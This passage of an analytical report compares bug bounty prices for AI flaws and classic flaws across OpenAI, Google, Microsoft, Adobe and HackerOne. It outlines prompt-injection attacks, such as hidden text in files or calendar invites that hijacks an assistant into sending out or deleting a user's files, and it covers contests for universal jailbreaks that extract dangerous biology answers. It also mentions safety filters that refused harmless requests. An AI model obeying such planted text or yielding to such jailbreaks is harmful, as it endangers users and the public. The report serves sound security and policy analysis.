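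The security programme has paid far more often, but its average reward was also small. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported that it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026. Quinn gave a slightly later count of 417 and a three-month average of about $591. At that time the security programme's maximum was more than 13 times the safety programme's, yet the average payments differed by less than $100. Two safety rewards are too few for a firm comparison, and the security average has probably risen since the November increase.

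### How Google's AI programme sets rewards

Google began paying for flaws in generative AI in October 2023, within an existing programme for abuse of its products. In October 2025 it moved them into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. The new programme covers a flaw if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The mailbox-number flaw would not qualify, even in a Google AI product, because it does not involve the model.

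Google bases the reward on what the attacker achieves and which of three groups the product belongs to. Flagship products are the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Those core applications include Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). Standard products include AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and non-core Workspace applications. The third group covers most other AI features in Google products.

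The table's figures for the two best-paid types of harm come from SecurityWeek. The reward limits for other types come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, and the lowest reward comes from VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

| Type of harm | What the attacker does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
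| Sensitive data exfiltration | Takes private information without the user's approval | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Phishing enablement | Plants convincing fake content on a Google site where other users will see it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's complete, confidential parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Lastingly changes the material that a victim's assistant works from | $5,000 |
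| Access control bypass | Extracts data that is not security-sensitive | Less than $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops a service for other people | $100 in standard products |

Google also accepts reports of ways to switch on server-side features without authorisation. The $20,000 maximum was still in place in mid-2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Google adjusts the base reward for report quality and novelty, which can bring the total to $30,000.

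SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the programme's scope. This seems to contradict the table, because prompt injection is an obvious way to cause a rogue action, and the Effective Altruism Forum essay gives it as an example of one. Google probably pays for certain harms that result from a prompt injection, but not for the injection itself. For example, hidden text that makes Gemini delete the user's files could earn $20,000, but if it only makes Gemini write a silly summary, that is a content issue, which Google asks people to report through the product itself.

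Some attacks fit two rows of Google's reward table. In one of the essay's examples, an attacker sends a calendar invitation that makes the victim's assistant take actions the victim never intended. Google could call that context manipulation, which pays up to $5,000, or a rogue action, which pays up to $20,000. Google has said that a single panel will decide all rewards and pay the highest possible amount across its tables for abuse and security problems. If the panel chose between rows in the same way, the researcher would benefit from the higher limit.

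Google has a separate category that pays much more for flaws that let an attacker break into a server, which might well be how a thief would get a model's parameters. This may explain why the reward for model theft is only $5,000, when a copy of a leading model would be worth vastly more.

### Google pays more for many classic flaws

Google has a separate reward table for classic flaws in its web services. The sums below come from an early 2025 version of that table. Google defines a Tier 0 site as one where a critical flaw could compromise a user's account, and a Tier 1 site as one where a flaw could disclose particularly sensitive data.

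| What the attacker gets | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Normal Google applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code running on a Google server | $101,010 | $101,010 | $75,000 |
| Highly sensitive personal data, through a failed access check | $50,000 | $50,000 | $31,337 |
| Other personal or confidential data, through a failed access check | $31,337 | $20,000 | $13,337 |
| Code running in a victim's browser (cross-site scripting) | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

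If Gmail had the mailbox-number flaw, Google would probably price it in the Tier 1 column, because one of Google's worked examples puts Google Chat there. The flaw would then earn $20,000, or $50,000 if Google counted the exposed mail as highly sensitive personal data. A hidden-text attack that stole the same mail through Gemini would have a base limit of $15,000. Microsoft also prices the mailbox-number flaw above the hidden-text attack, by a wider margin.

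Google pays the same for rogue actions as for cross-site scripting on its two most sensitive tiers, $20,000 on the first and $15,000 on the second. Microsoft also puts prompt injection in the same price group as cross-site scripting. Both attacks use the victim's permissions and usually reach one victim at a time, while an attacker who runs code on a server may reach everyone's data at once. This would explain why both companies pay much more for code execution, though neither gives it as a reason.

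Google's rewards for AI flaws fall less steeply from important products to minor ones than its rewards for classic flaws. The maximum for an AI flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data drops from $15,000 in a flagship product to $10,000 in the lowest product group. The reward for a classic flaw, a failed access check that exposes personal data, drops from $31,337 on a Tier 0 site to $500 on a low-priority one. The product groups don't match exactly, but a researcher may earn more for a leak in one of Google's lesser AI features than for a classic leak in an obscure web application.

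Google's largest rewards are also for classic flaws. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports a new top reward for architectural flaws in Google's cloud service that give an attacker full administrative control. The $250,000 reward is more than 12 times the highest base reward for an AI-specific flaw.

Google's bug bounty programme for its Chrome browser, which is separate from its AI programme, now has reward categories for problems in AI features, according to *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

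### What Google has paid for AI flaws

In the first year or so, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid just over $50,000, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, close to the rate for Google's bounty programmes overall.

By October 2025, Google's total rewards for flaws in AI products had passed $430,000. Most of the increase probably came from a live hacking event on AI that Google held in Tokyo in April 2025, which produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. Together with the earlier $50,000, the Tokyo rewards slightly exceed the figure Google gave in October. Google may have counted some of the Tokyo findings as ordinary flaws, or approved some of the payments later.

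Google's figures for the Tokyo event average roughly $5,700 per report. A similar event for cloud products that June paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. These averages include any reports that earned nothing, and both events were by invitation, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher would receive. But the gap is consistent with Google's higher list prices for serious classic flaws.

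Google's AI total of $430,000 over two years is small beside the more than $17 million it paid across all its bounty programmes in 2025.

### Adobe's AI Bonus Tier

Adobe has added a third reward tier, exclusively for AI-related findings, to its bounty programme. A top-tier critical vulnerability in one of the listed AI products can earn up to $15,000. Adobe's announcement doesn't include amounts for less serious flaws.

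The list has 12 entries, all in web applications. It includes the AI assistants in Acrobat, Express and Photoshop, the Firefly image and video models, and Lightroom's AI editing. Adobe plans to add mobile and desktop products.

Adobe justifies the tier by saying that AI brings a new class of security problems that requires specialised expertise, and that the $15,000 limit recognises "the depth of skill and effort required" to find meaningful flaws. Adobe also mentions the impact of AI security research in the announcement, but most of its explanation concerns the researcher's work. On this reasoning, two flaws that do the same damage could deserve different rewards because one takes rarer skills to find.

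It is less clear which kinds of flaw qualify for Adobe's bonus. The bonus applies to vulnerabilities in the listed AI products, and the announcement doesn't require the model to play a part in the attack. Adobe's guidance, however, covers AI-specific attacks such as prompt injection and "model abuse", and the data leaks it describes come through AI-generated output. If Acrobat's AI Assistant had the mailbox-number flaw, a researcher could reasonably ask for the AI rate, though the same request would fail under Google's definition of an AI issue.

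Adobe also publishes a list of AI-specific exclusions, so a prompt injection doesn't qualify automatically. Readers can't tell from the announcement how large the bonus is for a given flaw without knowing the ordinary reward.

### Pricing one hijacked agent

With a few assumptions, the attack from the start of the section can be priced under all three methods. The hidden text is in a file that the victim asks the assistant to read. The attack works 60% of the time, and the researcher proves it with two test accounts, writes an excellent report and recommends a practical defence. Google's assistant is in a flagship product, and Adobe's is on the list of AI products. Each company gives the flaw the highest rating its rules allow.

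| How the company treats the report | Highest base reward | With bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: hijacked agent, safety programme | $7,500 | None announced |
| OpenAI: critical flaw, security programme | $30,000 | Depends on the report and the loyalty tier |
| Google: sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Google: rogue action | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Adobe: critical flaw, AI Bonus Tier | $15,000 | None announced |

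Google's bonus figures use its 1.5 multiplier for reports of exceptional quality. To earn the multiplier in the programme for classic flaws, a researcher must include a root-cause analysis and propose a patch or an effective mitigation. OpenAI gives no bonus for similar work, but requires a mitigation before it will pay the full $7,500.

Which of Google's two categories applies depends on what the agent did. Sending files to a stranger is most naturally data exfiltration. If the hidden text instead made the agent delete the files, the attack would be a rogue action and the base limit would rise by $5,000. OpenAI's safety programme has the same maximum for both attacks.

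If the attack works only 5% of the time, it falls below OpenAI's threshold for hijacked agents and may earn nothing, unless staff accept it as a high-impact probabilistic exploit. Google and Adobe haven't announced a minimum success rate. Google's rules for classic flaws allow a lower reward when an attack is possible but impractical, though a 5% attack that costs nothing to repeat shouldn't count as impractical. The greater risk at Google is that staff fail to reproduce it.

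OpenAI's low price is the hardest to justify by the damage a flaw can do. A researcher could earn four times as much for showing how to steal the same files through a critical classic flaw. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, but its safety programme applies a single limit of $7,500 to all the problems it covers, including much milder ones such as evading an account ban. Google sets a separate limit for the theft of private data, which is three times its limit for context manipulation.

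## How are jailbreaks and harmful output priced when they have no severity rating?

Without a severity rating, companies either exclude jailbreaks and harmful output from their bounty programmes or set a target in advance and pay a researcher who reaches it. Most standing programmes pay nothing for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. In OpenAI's private contest, a jailbreak that gets answers to a whole set of dangerous biology questions can earn $50,000.

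### What vendors exclude, and why

The best evidence on how common the exclusions are comes from the study of 264 AI vendors by Piao and colleagues. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's reporting rules on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 sets of rules, of which 48 mentioned AI flaws, and sorted 422 passages from those 48 by theme. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

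They divided the vendors into three postures.

| Posture | Vendors | Who is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage AI reports and explain what they want; 29 simply list AI products or flaws in their ordinary rules; 8 send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 66 have their own rules or contact address with no mention of AI; 49 use a bounty platform that has added AI categories to its form |
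| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel for reports of any kind; 7 explicitly refuse AI reports |

Almost all the vendors labelled "restrictive" accept no security reports at all, so they have not singled out AI. A vendor labelled "proactive" may still refuse to pay for jailbreaks, as Google does. OpenAI was in the group with an unpaid channel because the study's data end in August 2025, before the company announced its Safety Bug Bounty. The proactive vendors and the seven explicit refusals add up to 53, which doesn't match the count of 48 policies.

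Few policies mention jailbreaks or content issues, and those that do mostly exclude them. Jailbreaking was in scope at three of the 11 vendors that mentioned it, and hallucination, in which a model invents facts, at one of seven. Harmful output was in scope at 10 of 22, but the study combines it with "insecure" output, so some of those 10 vendors may have meant technical flaws. Tripadvisor was the first vendor in the sample to mention AI in its rules, when it excluded its AI systems in December 2018.

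Vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problems were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

Google told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a good reason to ignore a jailbreak that produces a rude limerick, but a poor one when the output is instructions for a poison, which could harm someone else who may never have used the chatbot.

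### OpenAI's argument that a jailbreak is not a bug

OpenAI was one of the two vendors that said they couldn't patch such problems. When OpenAI (2023) opened its bounty programme, it excluded "model safety issues" and asked people to report them on a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, its reason was that "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI also says in the programme's Bugcrowd rules that dealing with these issues often takes substantial research.

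Jailbreaks are as hard to count as prompt injections. If a hundred different wordings produced the same instructions for a poison, a programme that pays per flaw would have to decide whether to count them as one flaw or a hundred.

Retraining and filters are as incomplete a fix for jailbreaks as they are for prompt injection, and they can also block harmless questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built filters to stop jailbreaks as part of a research project. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs.

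The argument is too broad, however, because it applies equally to prompt injection, which OpenAI pays for in its Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws outside that programme's listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps", so it still applies much the same test as in 2023.

OpenAI has also begun to handle jailbreaks much as software companies handle bugs. For GPT-5.6, it said it reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks people report. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing, as developers do to check that old bugs have not come back.

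An outside report can lead to a quick correction. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests done for OpenAI before the model's release. An early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one type of dangerous biology request. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. A corrected version refused every request in the test. The flaw was a missing refusal, which is easier to repair than a jailbreak, and the versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along.

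According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher found that Claude was still vulnerable to a jailbreak that Anthropic had marked as resolved.

OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to pay for every bad output, because the supply is unlimited. It is a weaker reason to pay for no jailbreaks at all, because a company can block a particular jailbreak and test later whether it stays blocked, even though it can't rule out new ones.

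### A prize for a fixed target

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid the counting problem by running contests. Each company writes a set of dangerous questions and offers a prize for a universal jailbreak, which here means one method that gets the model to answer all of them.

| Announced | Model | Target | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude, with unreleased safeguards | A set number of harmful questions (ten in the test) | $15,000 |
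| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public demo | Eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with unreleased safeguards | Questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five biology questions | $25,000 |
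| In force by mid-2026 | Anthropic's latest model | A set of biology questions | $35,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | A biology challenge | $50,000 |

Anthropic's pages confirm the reported rise in its standing offers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) and up to $35,000 in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In 2024 it was interested in cyberattacks as well as weapons, but by May 2025 it had dropped cyberattacks, and the current programme covers only biological threats. Its safeguards also became harder to beat, so the higher maximum doesn't mean that Anthropic now pays more than twice as much for the same find.

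OpenAI's first biology contest, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered a top prize of $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer. The winning prompt had to get answers to all ten of the contest's questions from a fresh chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. A team that needed several prompts to get all ten answers could win $10,000.

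For the next contest OpenAI halved the number of questions. The terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also dropped the fixed second prize and limited testing to the model in one product, the desktop version of Codex. Fewer questions can make the target much easier to reach. Suppose a jailbreak gets a full answer to any one question 90% of the time, and the results are independent. Its chances of clearing the whole set in one attempt are:

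ten questions: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

five questions: 0.9⁵ = 0.59

The five questions may have been harder, though, and OpenAI publishes neither set.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and turned the contest into an ongoing private programme. It says it will tell participants about changes in scope, so outsiders may not know which of its newer models qualify.

### What the contests have found

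Anthropic has published more about its results than OpenAI, which didn't mention any winners when it raised its prize. In Anthropic's first contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past the prototype filters. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

The public demo of an improved version ran for a week in February 2025. Its 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had promised $10,000 to the first person to clear every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It decided to reward the other two as well and paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of the participants' combined time.

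Anthropic later rebuilt the filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports more than 1,700 hours of testing on the new system with no universal jailbreak so far. That sounds like clear progress, but the number of hours is too small to establish it. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If testers found them at the same average rate in the new system, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would be:

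e^(−1,700 ÷ 3,700) = 0.63

The result would therefore be likely even if the new filters were no better. This is only a rough check, because testers' hours are not really equivalent. Anthropic has stronger evidence elsewhere, where one change to the design cut successful attempts by human testers by more than half, and 198,000 attempts on the new system revealed only one high-risk vulnerability.

An unclaimed prize can mean that a model is well protected, that too few people tried, or that the prize was too small for the work. OpenAI's other spending suggests that little of its testing depends on the prize. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, the search would have cost as much as 14 prizes of $50,000.

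### A pass mark in place of a severity rating

With a pass mark, staff make most of the judgement about harm when they choose the questions, rather than after a report arrives, as they would with a severity scale. They don't have to compare serious output, such as instructions for making a poison, with trivial output, such as a rude poem, because no question asks for the trivial kind. A company that pays only the first winner also knows the most it could have to pay.

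Staff still have to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to count. In the February 2025 demo, Anthropic used Claude as an automated grader, which compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that regrading with an improved grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. That figure is low, but it doesn't measure how often the grader was right.

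Deciding whether a jailbreak was universal also took judgement. The entrant with the borderline jailbreak cleared all eight questions but had to adapt the method for some of them. An automated count of correct answers could not determine whether that was one jailbreak or several, the same problem OpenAI raised in 2023.

Anthropic's current programme has partly returned to a severity rating by paying on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Researchers can see the $35,000 maximum but not the grading rubric, so they can't predict what a moderately good jailbreak will earn.

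### What the pass mark misses

The most obvious gap in pricing is partial successes. All 339 participants in Anthropic's demo passed the first question, and only four passed the eighth. The questions may have varied in difficulty, but many people evidently got an answer that the safeguards should have blocked. Those answers earned no money under the contest's rules. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because one person can use it for every step of a project, or share it with others who have different aims. But someone who wants the answer to a single question only needs a jailbreak that works on that question.

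OpenAI says it may give smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, but it doesn't publish the amounts. A researcher who has succeeded on four questions out of five therefore doesn't know whether to report the result or keep working on the fifth. If they keep working, OpenAI remains unaware of the weakness in the meantime.

The prizes also cover very few kinds of harm. A jailbreak that reliably produced racist abuse or election falsehoods would win nothing in the current contests and would usually earn nothing in standing programmes, including Microsoft's for Copilot.

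OpenAI and Anthropic also limit who can take part, selecting participants from applications and requiring a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI looks for experience in AI testing, security or biology, and for GPT-5 it asked for a track record and a 150-word plan. Some selection is sensible when the work is extracting dangerous biological information. Anthropic's stated reason in 2025 was that a small group let it respond quickly to submissions. However, anyone could try its public demo, and someone found a universal jailbreak within a week.

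The agreements also bar participants in Anthropic's programme from disclosing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has resolved it. Other companies therefore can't check their own products for the same weakness, as they can after ordinary coordinated disclosure. However, publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would carry risks too.

### Would paying for more kinds of harm bring in more reports?

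Piao and colleagues compared vendors' rules with public records of harm. They took 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports, and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the linked incidents, and misinformation for another 15%. Only 5% of vendors treated such content as in scope.

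The researchers also examined 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (the abstract gives 260). More than half dealt with attacks on models, such as poisoning the training data or stealing the model. Vendors' rules are therefore closer to security research than to the public record of what has gone wrong.

Part of this mismatch comes from the sources. Journalists are more likely to write about a chatbot's racist answer than about a data leak that the company quietly fixed, and security conferences publish papers about security. A share of incidents is also hard to compare with a share of vendors, because a few large companies account for many of the incidents. OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of company mentions.

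*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that companies should pay for far more, including any jailbreak that yields dangerous information. Many people already find jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media, and a reward might persuade them to tell the company first. Anthropic seems to accept some of this reasoning, since one stated aim of its programme is to collect reports of publicly available jailbreaks in a single channel. In May 2025 it also opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, though according to the essay it didn't promise payment.

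The claim that unpaid problems go unreported is much less certain. The 41% of incidents that involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation still became known, mostly through the press. People will also look for jailbreaks without being promised money, as they did in Anthropic's demo for two days before the company announced any prizes. No company has published a comparison of how many useful reports it receives with and without a reward, so the size of a reward's effect is unknown.

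The usual argument against paying for every bad output is that reports would swamp the programme. OpenAI's original programme attracted more than 4,500 hackers, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, and Bugcrowd found that some still needed training before they could find serious flaws. But almost anyone can get a chatbot to produce something objectionable. If each of those hackers sent in ten bad outputs and OpenAI paid its 2023 minimum of $200 for each, it would owe $9 million. Checking the reports at ten minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

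This is a strong objection to paying for content issues in general, but a weaker one to the essay's narrower proposal to pay for dangerous information, because the company could reject any report that falls below a high threshold of harm. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content issues through a dedicated reporting channel and by monitoring how people use their products, which would reveal trends without anyone having to price each answer. They don't argue for bringing content issues into scope.

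The essay suggests using language models to grade public submissions cheaply. Anthropic's demo gives some support for this, but only for fixed questions, where the grader could compare each submission with an answer from a model without safeguards. A hateful joke or a misleading news summary has no such reference answer, and whether it is harmful enough to pay for may depend on who reads it.

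## Do AI flaws really pay more than classic ones?

At the same company and severity, AI-specific flaws usually pay the same as classic flaws or less. The clearest exception is Microsoft's programme for business applications. Average pay for AI reports on HackerOne rose by about 42% in the year to June 2025, but HackerOne reported only growth rates, which don't show whether AI reports paid more than others.

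The impression that AI flaws pay more is common. *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, an article by Williams on HackerOne's own site, calls AI a "High Reward Surface" but gives no pay figures to support this.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison keeps the company, the severity and the quality of the report the same, and keeps list prices apart from realised pay.

The size of a reward depends most on which company pays it. Wordfence (2025), which pays for flaws in WordPress software, reported an average reward of about $48 for cross-site scripting in August 2025. Google's list price for the same type of flaw goes up to $20,000. Google's limit for an AI-specific flaw is also $20,000, which is more than 400 times Wordfence's average, but none of that difference is due to AI.

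Report quality matters too, since an incomplete Copilot report earns a tenth of the full reward.

Advertised rewards can be far higher than what researchers receive. The security company Sophos offers up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows protection software that lets an attacker run code without any action by the victim. In 2025 it received seven valid reports about that product and paid $9,600 in total, with no more than $2,000 for any single report.

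### HackerOne's 42% rise

The largest set of realised payments comes from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025. Valid AI reports rose by 210% over the previous year, and total rewards for them rose by 339%. Reports therefore grew to 3.10 times their earlier number and rewards to 4.39 times their earlier total:

4.39 ÷ 3.10 = 1.42

Average pay per valid AI report rose by about 42%. The average bounty of every kind rose by only 4%, to $1,090.

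The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. HackerOne paid $81 million for 84,900 valid reports, or about $954 each, so its $1,090 average probably leaves out valid reports that earned nothing. A closer match to the AI figure comes from the growth in total pay (13%) and in valid reports (7%):

1.13 ÷ 1.07 = 1.06

Pay per valid report of any kind thus rose by about 6%, still far less than for AI.

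The 42% growth rate doesn't show how much AI reports earned at the start. If they averaged $500 in the first year, a 42% rise would bring the average to about $710, well below $954. If they averaged $1,000, it would reach about $1,420.

*AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025) puts HackerOne's rewards for AI flaws at more than $2.1 million, under 3% of all the money paid. At that total, AI reports earned more than the $954 average only if there were fewer than about 2,200 of them. HackerOne counted 1,121 programmes that had AI in scope or received a valid AI report, so the answer depends on whether those programmes averaged fewer than about two valid AI reports each.

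Classic flaws don't have a single price either. HackerOne lists total rewards and the number of valid reports for 13 types of flaw, none of them specific to AI. Dividing rewards by reports gives the averages below for seven of the types.

| Type of classic flaw | Total rewards | Valid reports | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking a server into making requests | $1,521,303 | 822 | $1,851 |
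| Code injection | $1,715,704 | 1,043 | $1,645 |
| Insecure direct object reference, such as the mailbox-number flaw | $7,610,517 | 6,016 | $1,265 |
| SQL injection | $1,302,696 | 1,213 | $1,074 |
| Cross-site scripting | $8,377,704 | 13,197 | $635 |
| Information disclosure | $4,682,524 | 8,013 | $584 |
| Misconfiguration | $2,717,656 | 6,105 | $445 |

The average payout for an AI flaw would have been $1,400 if there had been 1,500 valid reports, which is more than for flaws like the one involving mailbox numbers, but only $525 if there had been 4,000, which is less than for cross-site scripting.

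### What could lie behind the rise

The 42% could come from higher prices for AI flaws, but several other changes would produce the same figure.

Programmes may have started paying for reports that they used to accept without a reward. If the share of valid AI reports that earned money rose from 50% to 71%, average pay per valid report would rise by 42% without any change in the size of rewards.

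A few large rewards could also explain the higher average. At the previous year's average, the same number of reports would have earned about $1.5 million instead of $2.1 million. Twenty rewards of $30,000 would account for almost all of the difference.

The category is also broad. HackerOne classed 65% of the increase in valid AI reports as security issues, such as prompt injection, model manipulation and exposed endpoints, and 35% as safety issues, such as misuse and unreliable output. An exposed endpoint (a way into a service that the company left open) may well be a classic flaw, and many of the safety reports must be content issues. The total may also include prizes for jailbreaks, since Anthropic's model safety programme runs on HackerOne. HackerOne doesn't break down the payouts by group.

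In *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, some of HackerOne's experts take the increase in payments for AI findings, along with the growing number of AI products open to testing, as a clear indication that organisations value this research more. That is a fair reading of total payments, but most of their growth came from an increase in the number of reports. If average pay per report had not changed, total rewards would still have risen by 210%.

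The next year's figures don't show whether AI flaws pay more, because the summary of HackerOne (2026) gives no pay figure for them. HackerOne reports $89.1 million in bounties and 92,194 valid reports overall for the year to June 2026, or about $966 per report. It also reports that valid AI reports grew by 222% in two years. They had already grown by 210% in the first year, so the second added only about 4%, if HackerOne counted them the same way throughout.

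In 2025 HackerOne reported that the number of programmes with AI in scope or a valid AI report had risen 270% in a year. A year later its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that the number with AI in scope had doubled in two years. If both figures used the same definition, the number would have fallen by nearly half in the second year. A change of definition is much more likely, and it could also affect the counts of AI reports.

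### List prices within one company

List prices allow a better comparison because the same company sets both rewards. The table uses the highest base reward, excluding bonuses, for a flaw that exposes another user's private data. The AI-specific flaw is a prompt injection, and the classic one is a failed access check or ordinary information disclosure.

| Programme | AI-specific flaw | Classic flaw | AI-specific flaw earns |
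|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | $8,000 | $12,000 | Less |
| Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot event | $8,000 | $8,000 | The same |
| Microsoft, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform | $30,000 | $12,000 | More |
| OpenAI, safety and security programmes | $7,500 | $30,000 | Less |
| Google, leading products | $15,000 | $20,000 | Less |
| Adobe, listed AI products | $15,000 | Not announced | Apparently more |

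Some of these results depend on which classic flaw is used for comparison. The consumer Copilot price for AI flaws is the same as the price for cross-site scripting, but $22,000 lower than the price for code injection. The Dynamics 365 and Power Platform price for AI flaws is higher than the price for any classic flaw in that programme.

Staff could also classify the report in a way that removes the difference in two of the "less" rows. Microsoft might treat the prompt injection as information disclosure, and OpenAI might move it to the security programme. Google's gap could be wider, because its classic list price rises to $50,000 if the exposed data is highly sensitive. That price comes from an early 2025 table, so it may have changed.

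The last row says "apparently" because Adobe describes the AI tier as offering "enhanced rewards" without giving its ordinary ones.

These companies aren't a representative sample. Piao and colleagues' broader count covers 33 programmes, of which 20 paid the same for AI and classic flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less. But the count mixes different kinds of AI flaw, and it ends in August 2025, before OpenAI raised its security rewards.

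The highest advertised rewards are for classic flaws. Microsoft advertises up to $250,000 in its programmes for devices and on-premises software and up to $100,000 for cloud services. Its highest base reward for an AI-specific flaw is $30,000, in the Dynamics 365 and Power Platform programme.

Data on what individual companies have actually paid for both AI and classic flaws is much scarcer, and the available figures don't suggest a premium for AI. Google's AI event in Tokyo paid less than half as much per report as its cloud event, and OpenAI's first two safety rewards were slightly smaller than its average security reward. Neither comparison controls for severity.

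### Richer companies and striking rewards

Companies with AI bounties may be the ones that pay well for every kind of flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that run AI bounties.

A simple example shows how this can create a premium that no company pays. A large company offers $5,000 for any high-severity flaw and a small one offers $500. The large company receives eight of every ten AI reports but only two of every ten classic reports. The averages are:

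AI flaws: 0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × $500 = $4,100

Classic flaws: 0.2 × $5,000 + 0.8 × $500 = $1,400

AI flaws appear to pay almost three times as much, although each company pays the same for both.

Pay on HackerOne varies enough between programmes and industries that it could distort a comparison of AI and classic flaws. In the year to June 2025, the ten highest-paying programmes accounted for $21.6 million of the $81 million paid, and the top 100 for $51.4 million. The median reward for a critical flaw was $9,000 in internet and online services, three times the $3,000 in computer software. These medians are probably advertised rewards rather than actual payouts, because the equivalent average for cryptocurrency companies, $488,467, is more than half of what that whole industry paid in the year, but they still show that rewards differ widely by industry.

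However, AI is no longer confined to a few rich companies on HackerOne. Of its roughly 1,950 customer programmes, 1,121, or more than half, had some connection to AI. How much the mix of companies inflates the average AI bounty depends on how many of the paid AI reports went to the biggest spenders, which HackerOne doesn't report.

Publicity adds to the impression that AI flaws pay more. Companies announce maximum rewards and journalists put them in headlines, so readers hear about $30,000 for an AI flaw much more often than about OpenAI's $250 rewards. Totals can also mislead, because the average depends on whether it is calculated per researcher or per flaw. Microsoft (2025) announced $17 million in rewards for 344 researchers across all its programmes. That is about $49,000 per researcher, but less than $17,000 for each of the more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities they helped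 to identify.

### Severity in open-source AI software

AI flaws could also earn more on average because they are more severe. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), a poster at an IEEE security conference, offers some evidence for this. Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 reports on AI and other software from huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software that has specialised in AI projects since Protect AI bought it in mid-2023.

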